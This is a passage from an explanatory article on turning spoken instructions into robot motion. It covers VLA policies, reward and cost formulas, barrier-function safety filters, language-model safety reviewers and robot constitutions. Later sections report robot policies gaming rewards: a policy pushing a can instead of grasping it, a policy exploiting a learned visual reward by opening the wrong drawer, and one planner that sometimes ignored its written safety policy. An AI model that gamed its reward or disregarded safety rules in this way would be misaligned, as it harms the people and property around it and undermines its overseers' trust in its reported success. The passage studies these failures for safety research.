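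The contributions of the words, labels and pictures can be roughly separated. The policy followed unusual requests better than its predecessors even without subgoal images, so words were enough for much of the improvement in following instructions. On short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, it did about equally well with and without the images. But its predecessors also had less varied training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of richer language.

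The pictures helped more when the instructions went against the robot's training data or described something missing from it. They further improved performance on unusual requests and on the coached tasks. They were critical for success when the robot had to take food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite trip. The words still mattered, because the world model generated each picture from them. But that model had also learned from a vast number of web images, and could show the policy an outcome that the policy might not have inferred from the sentence.

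The labels mainly affected skill, and the version without them fell behind most in successes per hour. In a separate test on folding T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent of the recordings, or on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but could decline when the labels were left out. At run time, they always asked for a speed faster than most of the recordings, so these experiments show the value of knowing how a demonstrator moved but don't measure how precisely a user can control the robot's speed.

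These results are consistent with those of Park and colleagues. "Open the air fryer" names a small task and leaves the path, force and grip to the policy. Coaching breaks a long task into outcomes that the robot can already produce. Ai and colleagues don't report a test in which the robot has to do the same step in two specified ways, so it's unclear whether π0.7 would go round an invisible barrier.

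### Short commands from above

π0.7's high-level policy belongs to a family of layered systems, in which one model reads the situation and passes short commands down to another that moves the robot. RT-H, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is the most direct attempt to put motion into words. It first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward", then predicts the motor commands from the phrase, the task and the picture. Software wrote the training phrases by converting recorded movements of the arm into words, which produced more than 2,500 different phrases. A person can interrupt with another phrase, and the system can learn from these interruptions.

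Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025) uses larger units of instruction. Its upper model turns complicated requests and remarks made during the task, such as a complaint that something isn't trash, into simple commands, such as to pick up one slice of bread. Work from 2026 on steerable policies trains the lower model on structured steering commands to give the upper model more control than a list of subtasks allows.

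Layering reduces how much each sentence has to specify. If 2,500 phrases were equally likely, choosing one would supply about 11 bits. Five phrases in a row could supply about 56 bits during a single reach, and the upper model could correct a poor choice a moment later. "Move arm right" doesn't state a distance, but the upper model can check the scene after each small movement and stop giving the command when the arm has gone far enough.

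The drawback of these systems is their restricted vocabulary. Park and colleagues object that the lower model carries out commands like those in its training data and doesn't interpret free-form advice about movement. Their own results support the objection. The model that gave constant advice was in effect the upper model of such a system, and it did considerable harm when the lower model hadn't been trained on similar sentences. Training the lower model on segment-level sentences removed most of the harm.

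A restricted vocabulary is good enough for many uses. An upper model that can interpret "careful, it's hot" could translate it into a slower sequence of familiar movements. But it can't convey a distinction for which the lower model has no command, such as how firmly to grip a paper cup. The upper model also has to detect that the distinction matters, or it will pass down the same commands.

### Telling people about the body or the effect

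Coaches face a similar choice about what to put into words. A golf coach can direct attention to the swing of the arms, which is an internal focus, or to the swing of the club, which is an external one. In 1998, Gabriele Wulf and colleagues had people learn to make slalom movements on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that slides from side to side. They told some people to focus on pushing with the outer foot, and others to focus on pushing the wheels under that foot. The required movement was nearly identical, but the people told to focus on the wheels learned to make larger swings.

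In 2001, Wulf, McNevin and Shea proposed the constrained action hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that people who consciously try to control their limbs interfere with processes that would otherwise coordinate the movement automatically, and that attending to the movement's effect avoids this interference. Their evidence came from people balancing on a tilting board. Those who attended to markers on the board swayed less, made faster small adjustments, and reacted sooner to an unexpected sound than those who attended to their feet. The quicker reactions suggest that balancing took less of their attention.

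The constrained action hypothesis resembles Todorov and Jordan's minimal intervention principle, under which extra requirements on a movement can spoil the result. But the principle is about the controller's goal, whereas the hypothesis is about where a person directs attention when the goal stays the same.

By 2021 the evidence for an external focus looked very strong. In *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, Chua and colleagues combined the available experiments and found an average advantage of 0.26 standard deviations during practice and 0.58 in later retention tests. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, an advantage of 0.58 would put the average person with an external focus ahead of about 72 percent of those with an internal one.

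McKay and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* and reached a very different conclusion. They were concerned that researchers and journals may have reported favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, which can produce a large average effect even when the true effect is zero. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If only significant differences in the expected direction were published, every published experiment of that size would show an effect at least that large.

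They fitted several statistical models, some of which assume such selection took place, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The corrected advantages were 0.01 during performance, 0.15 for retention and 0.09 for transfer to a new version of the task. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the consensus that an external focus is always better.

The correction for missing experiments depends on assumptions about which results went unreported. Critics of such methods point out that they can be unreliable when the true effect varies between experiments, and McKay and colleagues found that it clearly did. For retention, the data favoured no effect over some effect by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly evidence either way. An external focus may therefore help with some skills or some learners. But the earlier averages are no longer a sound reason to prefer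 it in general, and the constrained action hypothesis has lost much of its support, since it was proposed to explain an advantage that may be close to zero.

The dispute is about which wording produces better movement. People can follow either kind of instruction; a skier, for example, can push with the outer foot when told to. The robots in Park and colleagues' experiments mostly lacked this more basic ability.

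Another reason to describe effects, unrelated to attention, is that robots have different bodies. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its shirt-folding demonstrations came from robots with other arms. Most came from a small robot, whose operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. With the large arms, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited their size and position. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, about the same as expert operators trying this task with the large arms for the first time. An instruction to tilt the gripper, though good advice for the small robot, would have been poor advice for the large arms.

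The instruction "keep the coffee level" applies to any arm that can hold a mug, but following "keep your wrist straight" may spill the coffee if the arm has a different shape. A speaker has to describe the body when the movement itself is the goal, as in a dance lesson, or when one part of the body is about to hit something.

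## Translating words into costs and enforced limits

If a policy doesn't reliably act on "keep the coffee level", engineers can use a language model to translate the words into mathematics, such as a score to maximise or a limit that must hold, for a controller to follow. Until recently, only a programmer could do this translation. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

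### Rewards and planner costs

A reward function gives each state of the world a score, and a planner or a learning algorithm looks for motions with a high total. In 2023, Language to Rewards and Eureka showed that language models can write such functions as short pieces of code. For the coffee, the process might go like this:

1. The model works out what the request implies: the mug should end up beside the laptop with the coffee still in it.
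2. It picks quantities that the robot can measure, such as the mug's distance d from a particular spot and its tilt θ.
3. It combines them in a formula, such as R = −d − wθ.
4. A planner searches for the motion with the highest total R, or a policy trains on R in simulation. If the result looks wrong, the model or a person revises the formula.

The weight w sets how much tilt counts relative to distance. With d in metres, θ in degrees and w = 0.01, a tilt of 30 degrees adds the same penalty as being 30 centimetres from the spot. With w = 0.1, the same tilt is equivalent to being three metres away. The instruction doesn't specify w, so the model has to set it, unless engineers infer it from demonstrations. A strong enough search will also exploit anything the formula leaves out.

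Other systems have the model write costs for a planner to minimise on the spot, with no training. In VoxPoser (2023), the model's code fills a three-dimensional map of the workspace with values that attract or repel the hand. In ReKep (2024), a vision model marks points on the objects, and the language model writes relations between the points. If r is the centre of the mug's rim, b the centre of its base and s the spot beside the laptop, a cost for the coffee might be

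C = ‖b − s‖² + w[1 − (r_z − b_z) / ‖r − b‖]

The fraction is the cosine of the tilt. The term in square brackets is therefore 0 for an upright mug, 0.13 at 30 degrees and 1 when the mug lies on its side. The cost has no joint terms, so the planner can use the arm's redundancy in any way. But the model has had to turn "next to" into the coordinates of s, and it still has to choose w.

### Movement primitives

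Dai, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *Language Movement Primitives*, have the language model adjust the shape of the path directly. A movement primitive is an equation that carries one quantity, such as the hand's height ξ, from its present value to a goal g:

T²ξ̈ = a[b(g − ξ) − Tξ̇] + f

The term with g − ξ acts like a spring that pulls the hand towards the goal, and the term with the velocity ξ̇ damps the motion so that the hand settles there. T stretches or compresses the movement in time. The forcing term f bends the path. It is a weighted sum of bumps spread over the movement, and it fades out at the end so that the hand still arrives at g. To lift a mug over an obstacle, the model raises the weights on the middle bumps in the equation for height.

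One model divides the request into subtasks, such as carrying a sponge to a plate. A second model sets the weights for five quantities: the hand's three coordinates, its rotation about the vertical axis, and the gripper. It also sets the height and angle at which the hand should arrive. A prompt explains what each kind of weight does. The model has no weights for tipping the hand, so it can't make the robot tilt a mug. The engineers set this useful default. The model's output doesn't include T either, so "slowly" could affect the motion only through the weights.

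On 31 real tabletop tasks with five trials each, the movement-primitive system succeeded on the first attempt 54 percent of the time. A system in which a language model writes code for a list of waypoints reached 35 percent, and the VLA π0.5, after training on five demonstrations per task, reached 28 percent. The movement-primitive system reached 65 percent when a person gave it up to three spoken-style corrections, such as "too high, you missed the sponge".

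Four of the tasks came in two versions, with and without obstacles that the instruction didn't mention. First-attempt success averaged 70 percent without the obstacles and 35 percent with them. Corrections raised success with obstacles to 80 percent, so the system could usually find an acceptable path once somebody told it what was wrong. But the researchers put the objects back in place before each new attempt, and some mistakes, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, can't be undone that way.

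The choice of mathematical representation also determines which motions are easy to ask for. The movement primitives wiped a plate in four of five trials, and the waypoint code never did. The waypoint code drew a circle and a five-pointed star every time, but the movement primitives never drew either. Dai and colleagues also report frequent failures on phrases such as "10 cm to the left", even though these state the distance.

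### Temporal logic

Rewards and costs are awkward for instructions about order, such as "keep the mug upright until it is beside the laptop". Linear temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "eventually", "next" and "until". With U for "until", this instruction becomes

upright U beside_laptop

If the mug tips over on the way, the formula is false, even if the rest of the trip goes well. Software can check the formula during the movement.

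The formula is useful only with a rule that decides when "upright" and "beside_laptop" are true. In *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025) make this rule a separate input. Their example is a robot that must read a meter and then check a valve for rust. The meter counts as read if the robot sees it from within a distance c, which can be large for a routine inspection and small in an emergency. In training, the robot earns 1 for completing the formula and −1 for violating it. It trains with many values of c, so users can later change c without retraining it.

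The same formula can therefore accept or reject a motion depending on the threshold. A mug tilted 12 degrees from vertical counts as "upright" if the limit is 15 degrees, but not if it is 10. Writing the instruction in logic makes the order of events exact, but leaves the allowed angle as unspecified as it was in English.

### Forbidden regions and the speed of approach

People can also use words to tell a robot where it must not go. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected more than 3,000 such sentences for simulated robots and grid worlds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. They trained a network to turn each sentence into a map of forbidden places and a limit on how often the robot may enter them. Some of the sentences contain exact figures, such as "Three feet is the minimum distance to all the dark blue circles". But the researchers had given those distances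 to the people who wrote the sentences, and people making everyday requests, such as asking for coffee, rarely think to specify a distance.

A safety filter can enforce a forbidden region whatever policy is driving the robot. It examines each command, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe command, usually the nearest one. Many filters rely on a barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For the coffee, let

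h(x) = (horizontal distance from the cup to the laptop) − 0.2 m

The distance is zero everywhere above the laptop, so h is negative there at any height. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Suppose the cup is 0.3 metres from the laptop, so that h is 0.1 metres, and α is 1 per second. The cup may then approach at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.25 metres per second towards the laptop and 0.1 metres per second sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 0.1 and leaves the sideways motion alone.

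The permitted speed falls as the cup gets closer. At the fastest permitted approach, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), so it gets ever closer to zero without crossing it. The value of α determines how abruptly the cup may come in:

| α (per second) | Permitted speed at h = 0.1 m | Shortest time for h to fall from 10 cm to 1 cm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.025 m/s | 9.2 s |
| 1 | 0.1 m/s | 2.3 s |
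| 4 | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 s |

The words conveyed that coffee could spill and ruin the laptop, but they didn't specify the 0.2-metre margin or α. Both choices have consequences that the speaker might dislike. With this margin, for instance, the robot can't put the mug down 15 centimetres from the laptop, although that is clearly "next to" it.

The filter keeps the cup outside the margin even if the policy ignores its instructions, as many do. This guarantee holds only if the robot knows where the laptop is, the cup starts outside the margin, and the arm can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and mentions two recent systems that apply them to the output of VLAs.

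### From "cup of water" to an enforced limit

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a case much like the coffee example. The system uses cameras to build a three-dimensional map in which each object is named. It then gives a language model the names of the object in the robot's hand and the objects around it. For "cup of water" and "laptop", the model classifies "above" as an unsafe position, calls for "caution" near the laptop, and specifies that the hand's rotation should be constrained.

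The designers had already decided what each answer means. For "above", software fits a smooth shape round the laptop and stretches it upwards beyond the robot's reach. The usual limit on the approach is dh/dt ≥ −h², where h is now a unitless number that grows with distance from this shape. In a demonstration of "caution", the limit was −¼h², so the cup could approach at most a quarter as fast as usual. The constraint on rotation adds a penalty for turning the hand, which discourages tilting but doesn't rule it out.

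People then steered the arm by remote control while it held various objects. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated at least one constraint 59 percent of the time without a filter, and 42 percent with a filter that prevented only collisions. With the full filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the 40 test runs. The filter didn't slow people down in a separate test, in which they moved 132 bottles per hour with it and 120 without it.

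The zero counts only violations of constraints that the system had generated. If the language model had omitted the laptop, carrying water over it wouldn't have counted as a violation. Brunke and colleagues therefore tested the translation separately, against a list of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked the model (GPT-4o) for everything at once, it found 78 percent of the correct constraints, and only 29 percent of its answers were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99 percent, and 60 percent of its answers were correct. The remaining answers were needless constraints, which are the safer kind of error because they only cause detours, while a missing constraint may lead to a ruined laptop. The figures are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their test data.

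Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried to do without the designers' dictionary of shapes. Their filter is a neural network that receives the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". It estimates the smallest value that h will ever reach if the robot takes the proposed action and then does its best to stay safe. This catches cases in which the hand is still far away but moving too fast to stop. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a block past objects it had orders to avoid:

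| Filter | Collisions | Block delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 100% |
| Network given exact object positions | 46% | 60% |
| Network given camera images | 46% | 40% |

Better vision alone wouldn't fix this, because the robot collided just as often when the network was given every object's exact position. The network did respond to the instructions. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object, it touched the object 26 percent of the time if the sentence forbade it and 74 percent of the time if the sentence didn't mention it. With objects that were new to the network, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the wording made little difference. The researchers also set the distance that counts as a collision themselves, since the instructions didn't specify it.

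In the same study, eleven vision-language models judged from pictures whether a robot had broken a rule. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 percent of the violations. Another detected 85.6 percent but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless scenes as violations.

### Rules that depend on what the objects are

A robot can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop along the same path that would be risky with a cup of coffee. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which introduced a family of Google DeepMind robot models, distinguishes physical safety, such as avoiding obstacles and limiting contact forces, from semantic safety, which requires understanding the scene. Nobody can list all the rules for semantic safety in advance.

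Sermanet and colleagues generate rules for robots from examples. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes several contexts for the picture. The context matters because grasping the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. For each context, the model writes good and bad instructions, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. A selection of these rules forms a robot constitution, which developers put in a model's prompt.

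The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's verdicts on instructions agree with people's. The best constitution reached 84.3 percent agreement. Automatic amendment, in which a model revises rules that give the wrong answer in difficult cases, raised another constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. These tests concern whether an instruction is desirable, so even a perfect score wouldn't determine how a robot should move. One of the researchers' examples of a semantic rule is to carry a wine glass upright, but someone still has to specify how far the glass may tilt.

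Numbers in a rule don't guarantee obedience either. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, in which a model receives a picture and the limits of a robot's body. One robot, for example, can lift 10 kilograms per arm and needs both arms for anything between 10 and 20. When asked to point to objects that met such limits, models broke them in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The leading models could identify the type of danger in a written scenario about 92 percent of the time, so they knew a good deal about risk. But to apply a 10-kilogram limit, a model also has to estimate an object's weight from the picture. Training a robotics model on only 200 further examples gave it a lower violation rate than any of these 2025 models.

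Newer tests measure behaviour over a whole task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, includes decisions about whether to stop or continue and decisions made under payload and reach limits.

In *LEASH* (November 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested a way to enforce rules without turning them into geometry. They observe that barrier functions cover only hazards that somebody has specified in advance. Their system keeps the safety policy in words and gives it to both the model that plans the robot's actions and a faster model that reviews them. The reviewer uses camera images to score the safety of the task, each action, and each release or pouring movement. The robot may proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold.

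In one test, the instruction was "Put the cup on the coaster on the right", and a laptop sat between the cup and the coaster. Without the safeguards, the planner moved the cup of water straight over the laptop. With them, the reviewer rejected that route and the planner found a way round. Over 92 simulated tasks, most unrelated to spills, the safeguards cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of actual or potential harm from 11.2 percent to zero, and safe completion rose slightly, from 79.0 to 80.8 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate fell only from 9.1 to 5.8 percent, partly because it sometimes ignored the policy. The safeguards added less than 2 percent to the time per task for the two GPT models the researchers timed.

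The same team wrote the tasks and the policy, so the policy may fit these hazards unusually well. With the safeguards, four planners caused no harm on a real arm, but each made only 13 runs, so the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in five. All four failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around somebody's hand and handing a person a knife. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the written policy from the effect of the reviewer. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that the models rarely planned for safety without a policy, which suggests that much of the benefit came from telling them what to look for.

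### Limits in safety standards

Industrial safety standards, by contrast, start with numbers. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1, which covers the hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting power and force when robots work beside people. A familiar speed limit for operating an industrial robot by hand is 250 millimetres per second. ISO/TS 15066 lists force limits by body part, including 140 newtons for a trapped hand and 65 for a trapped face.

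These limits need no interpretation of the task, and an inspector can measure whether a robot meets them. But because they don't take the task into account, they don't protect the laptop. A robot can meet them while carrying coffee over the keyboard at 200 millimetres per second, as long as it touches nobody. With α at 1 per second, the barrier function becomes stricter than the limit of 250 millimetres per second only when the cup is within 45 centimetres of the laptop, where a spill could damage it.

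Standards also specify how reliably a protective function must work, separately from what it should do. Hansen and Xu (2026) announce a newer robot model in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* and report that it stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the same kind of feature in earlier models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, similarly says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a complete system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site.

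### Has the gap only moved?

A sceptic can reply that translation only moves the gap between the words and the motion into the choice of w, the threshold for "upright", the 0.2 metres and α. The seven words about the coffee carry no more information than before, so a language model or an engineer who has never seen the desk now has to supply the details of how to carry the mug.

This is right about where the information comes from, but it also matters where the choices end up. Sermanet and colleagues defend written constitutions because people can read and change them, and that argument is stronger for a numerical limit. An owner who finds 20 centimetres too close can change the limit to 30 and predict the effect exactly. Nobody can do that with behaviour stored across billions of network weights, and the VLAs that Park and colleagues corrected in words did worse than if they had just tried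 again. Engineers can also measure a translator's errors before the robot moves, as Brunke and colleagues did.

The method determines how much of this benefit remains. A barrier function with a stated margin keeps nearly all of it. Tabbara and colleagues' network takes a plain sentence as input, but its representation of what the sentence forbids is as hard to inspect as any policy's. In LEASH, anyone can read the rules, but not why the reviewer scores one route above the threshold and another below it.

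People inspecting a formula are also much better at finding a wrong number than a missing one. Someone who reads h(x) will notice the 0.2 metres and may question it, but is less likely to notice that the formula leaves out the person about to reach across the desk. Brunke and colleagues assume that nothing in the scene moves except what the robot is holding, so their system wouldn't have accounted for that person either.

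## Motions that satisfy the words and are still unacceptable

A robot that learned by imitating careful people will usually carry coffee around a laptop, even if nobody tells it to. A robot that learned by trial and error, with a reward for getting the mug to the right place, may find that going over the keyboard works better. Both robots follow the same instruction, so whether an instruction is adequate can depend on how the robot was trained.

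### Copying and searching

VLAs are usually trained by imitation, which gives little probability to motions unlike those in the demonstrations, whether or not they would carry out the instruction. The policy therefore mostly produces the small subset of satisfying motions that resemble the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning on task success has no such preference for habit. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, apply it to a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations:

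1. The policy attempts the same task eight times, with extra randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A simulator checks whether each attempt reached the goal and gives it a reward R of 1 or 0.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is R minus the average reward of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and the others less probable.

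If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including a swing over the keyboard.

A robot might take the mug round the laptop in 99 attempts out of 100 and over the keyboard in the other. The detour is awkward, so the mug arrives only 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent by the shorter route over the keyboard. If developers repeatedly retrain the robot on its own successes, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the odds of it taking the short route grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in each round. After 17 rounds, it would go over the keyboard 91 percent of the time. Its success rate would have risen from 60 to 87 percent, so developers who looked only at that number would think the training had gone well.

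### Pushing instead of grasping

Li, Zuo and colleagues saw a policy change its method in this way. In every demonstration, a simulated robot moved a can next to a pot by grasping it, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object beside another. Success on the can task rose from 28.1 to 61.2 percent, although pushing may not account for all of the gain.

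Pushing the can instead of lifting it was harmless and arguably clever, because the can ended up in the right place and the robot couldn't drop it. But the reward would have been the same if the robot had pushed an open mug of coffee, or swept a phone off the table along the way.

Reinforcement learning still depends on the policy it starts from. When Li, Zuo and colleagues skipped the demonstrations for five tasks, success stayed at zero because there were no successes to reinforce. With 100 demonstrations, success on the can task rose from 9.4 to 51.6 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore find motions that satisfy the instruction but that no demonstrator used, though only if the policy happens to try them.

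A policy can succeed more often without becoming more responsive to the instruction. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) studied six combinations of model and benchmark, on which reinforcement learning raised average success from 60.8 to 86.3 percent. They then undid all the changes except those in the modules that signal how far the action head has got in refining noise into a motion. These modules receive neither the image nor the instruction, yet average success was still 80.9 percent. The rest of the network still processed the words, but most of the improvement came from a general change in how the policy produces motion. One model, however, lost most of its gain.

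### Opening the wrong drawer

A real kitchen has no simulator to check for success, so developers increasingly use a learned visual reward, a model that scores a robot's camera images against the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy optimises such a score. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of runs, and in another 14.1 percent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. They then trained it with a reward model called Robometer, a repaired version of Robometer, or the simulator's check of task completion.

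| Reward | Change in successes | Change in failures that opened the wrong drawer | Change in all runs that opened the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +15.7 points |
| Simulator's check | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Repaired Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

On a real arm, the policy opened only the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, and 10.0 percent after training with the simulator's check.

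The last column includes runs that opened only the wrong drawer, which didn't carry out the instruction, and runs that opened both drawers, which satisfied the words but had a side effect. Runs that opened both drawers increased by 4.8 points with Robometer and 3.4 points with the simulator's check, which gave them full credit. The 3.4-point increase is small and may just reflect the larger number of successes.

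Robometer was good at distinguishing successes from failures overall, because in most failures the robot achieved very little. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored well above those failures and almost as high as success. Luo, Xu and colleagues explain that training favours an outcome if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. They used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training then raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

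The repair edits the images to return objects the instruction doesn't name to their original places, then scores the run again. This removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer but doesn't penalise it, which fits the similar figures for the repaired reward and the simulator's check. If the arm knocked a phone off a desk, the edited images would show the phone back on the desk.

### When habits are not enough

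Policies trained by imitation also have a version of this problem. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four pretrained policies, without further training, on 97 simulated tasks that each had a safe solution and a more direct, unsafe one. In one task, the robot had to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stood on top of the can. In another, it had to carry a dumbbell past a fragile pair of glasses.

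The policies completed the task in 33.7 percent of runs, and 70.8 percent of those successes were unsafe. Asking them to work safely made almost no difference. When the instruction described the specific hazard, such as the bottle on the can, they completed the task in 22.0 percent of runs, and 73.2 percent of those successes were unsafe.

The tasks were designed to elicit mistakes, so these figures don't show how often successes are unsafe in an ordinary kitchen. But no reinforcement learning was done on these tasks, so it can't explain the unsafe successes. Imitating people protects the keyboard only if the demonstrations include similar situations and the policy learned the relevant part of what people did. A policy that has learned to pick up coffee cans may pick one up without first removing the bottle.

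### What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about rewards that omit some of what a person cares about. It assumes that:

- The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't keep raising one without eventually lowering another.
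- The reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises whenever one of those J rises.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot continues until it has pushed the reward as high as it can go.

If the robot settles in a state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the reward, so the robot would not yet have reached the best state.

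This may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. The main theorem covers cases where moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. In those cases, optimisation will push the person's utility down to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition harm is not guaranteed for some rewards.

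For a two-attribute example, let x be how promptly the coffee arrives and y how carefully the robot carries it. The scales have no natural zero, and the two compete, so that x + y ≤ 10. The person's loss is

2^(−x) + 2^(−y)

so each point of care that the robot gives up doubles the part of the loss that comes from carelessness. The reward is x alone, and the robot starts out slow and careful:

| Promptness x | Care y | Loss |
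| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | −5 | 32 |
| 20 | −10 | 1,024 |

Rewarding promptness helps at first because the robot was slower than the person wanted. After x = 5, every further gain in promptness makes things worse, and the final loss depends on how low care can go. The loss stops at about 1 if care can't fall below 0, but reaches 1,024 if care can fall to −10.

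### Does the theorem apply to a moving arm?

Rewards for physical tasks nearly always leave out some attributes, and some of these conflict with the rewarded ones. A mug that moves faster spills more easily, and a shorter path may pass closer to a keyboard or a person.

But redundancy means that many attributes don't compete. When the arm holds a lamp near a bystander, a reward for keeping the lamp still neither encourages nor discourages swinging the elbow into the person. The elbow could still hit them, but optimisation doesn't drive it towards the worst position.

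A reward for task success also has a maximum, unlike the reward in the theorem. Once the robot delivers the mug every time, it cannot earn more reward. If a bonus for speed is added, the robot can again earn more by moving faster, at least until its motors reach their limits.

Those limits also bound the harm. A small desk arm can ruin a laptop, but it can't make things arbitrarily bad. For an industrial arm near people, the bound is little comfort because the worst possible outcome is still so bad. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) mentions a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. For robots, the theorem is more useful for identifying which attributes are at risk than for predicting how much damage will occur.

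### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Employers have long dealt with agents who follow the letter of an agreement but not its intent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. The paper concludes that gaps in rewards are likewise routine and largely unavoidable.

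"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that learns to move boxes across an empty room, then encounters a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase and may knock it over. A human worker whose contract pays by the box will walk round it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it.

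A robot trained by imitation learns some implied terms from demonstrators who followed them. It may walk round vases because they did, but unlike the worker, it may not work out how to treat something they never encountered. If it is then rewarded only for moving boxes, it can unlearn even the terms it copied. Language models can state many of these terms, as the work on robot constitutions showed, but the terms affect training only if developers put them into the reward.

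Contract economics also suggests caution in rewarding what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. They point out that "get coffee" is several tasks, including not hurting anyone on the way. If developers can measure how fast a delivery is but not how careful, a weaker reward for speed may produce better deliveries overall.

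A broken vase is a side effect, a change to something that the task didn't mention. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for such changes:

R′ = R − λ × (change in everything the task doesn't mention)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, if the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly constant, a suitably chosen reward rises only when the person's utility does. They add that it is hard to make a robot do this when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

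Even with a complete list, the right size of penalty depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care about it very much. The penalty also covers only measured changes. If a simulator doesn't model liquids, a robot can train in it for years without getting a penalty for spilling coffee.

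### A penalty for leaving the prior

Another remedy avoids listing what might go wrong. It penalises the policy for moving away from its prior, which here is the policy π₀ that learned from demonstrations. Training maximises

E[R] − β D(π‖π₀)

where D is the relative entropy from the bits formula, now in natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(R(a)/β) / Z

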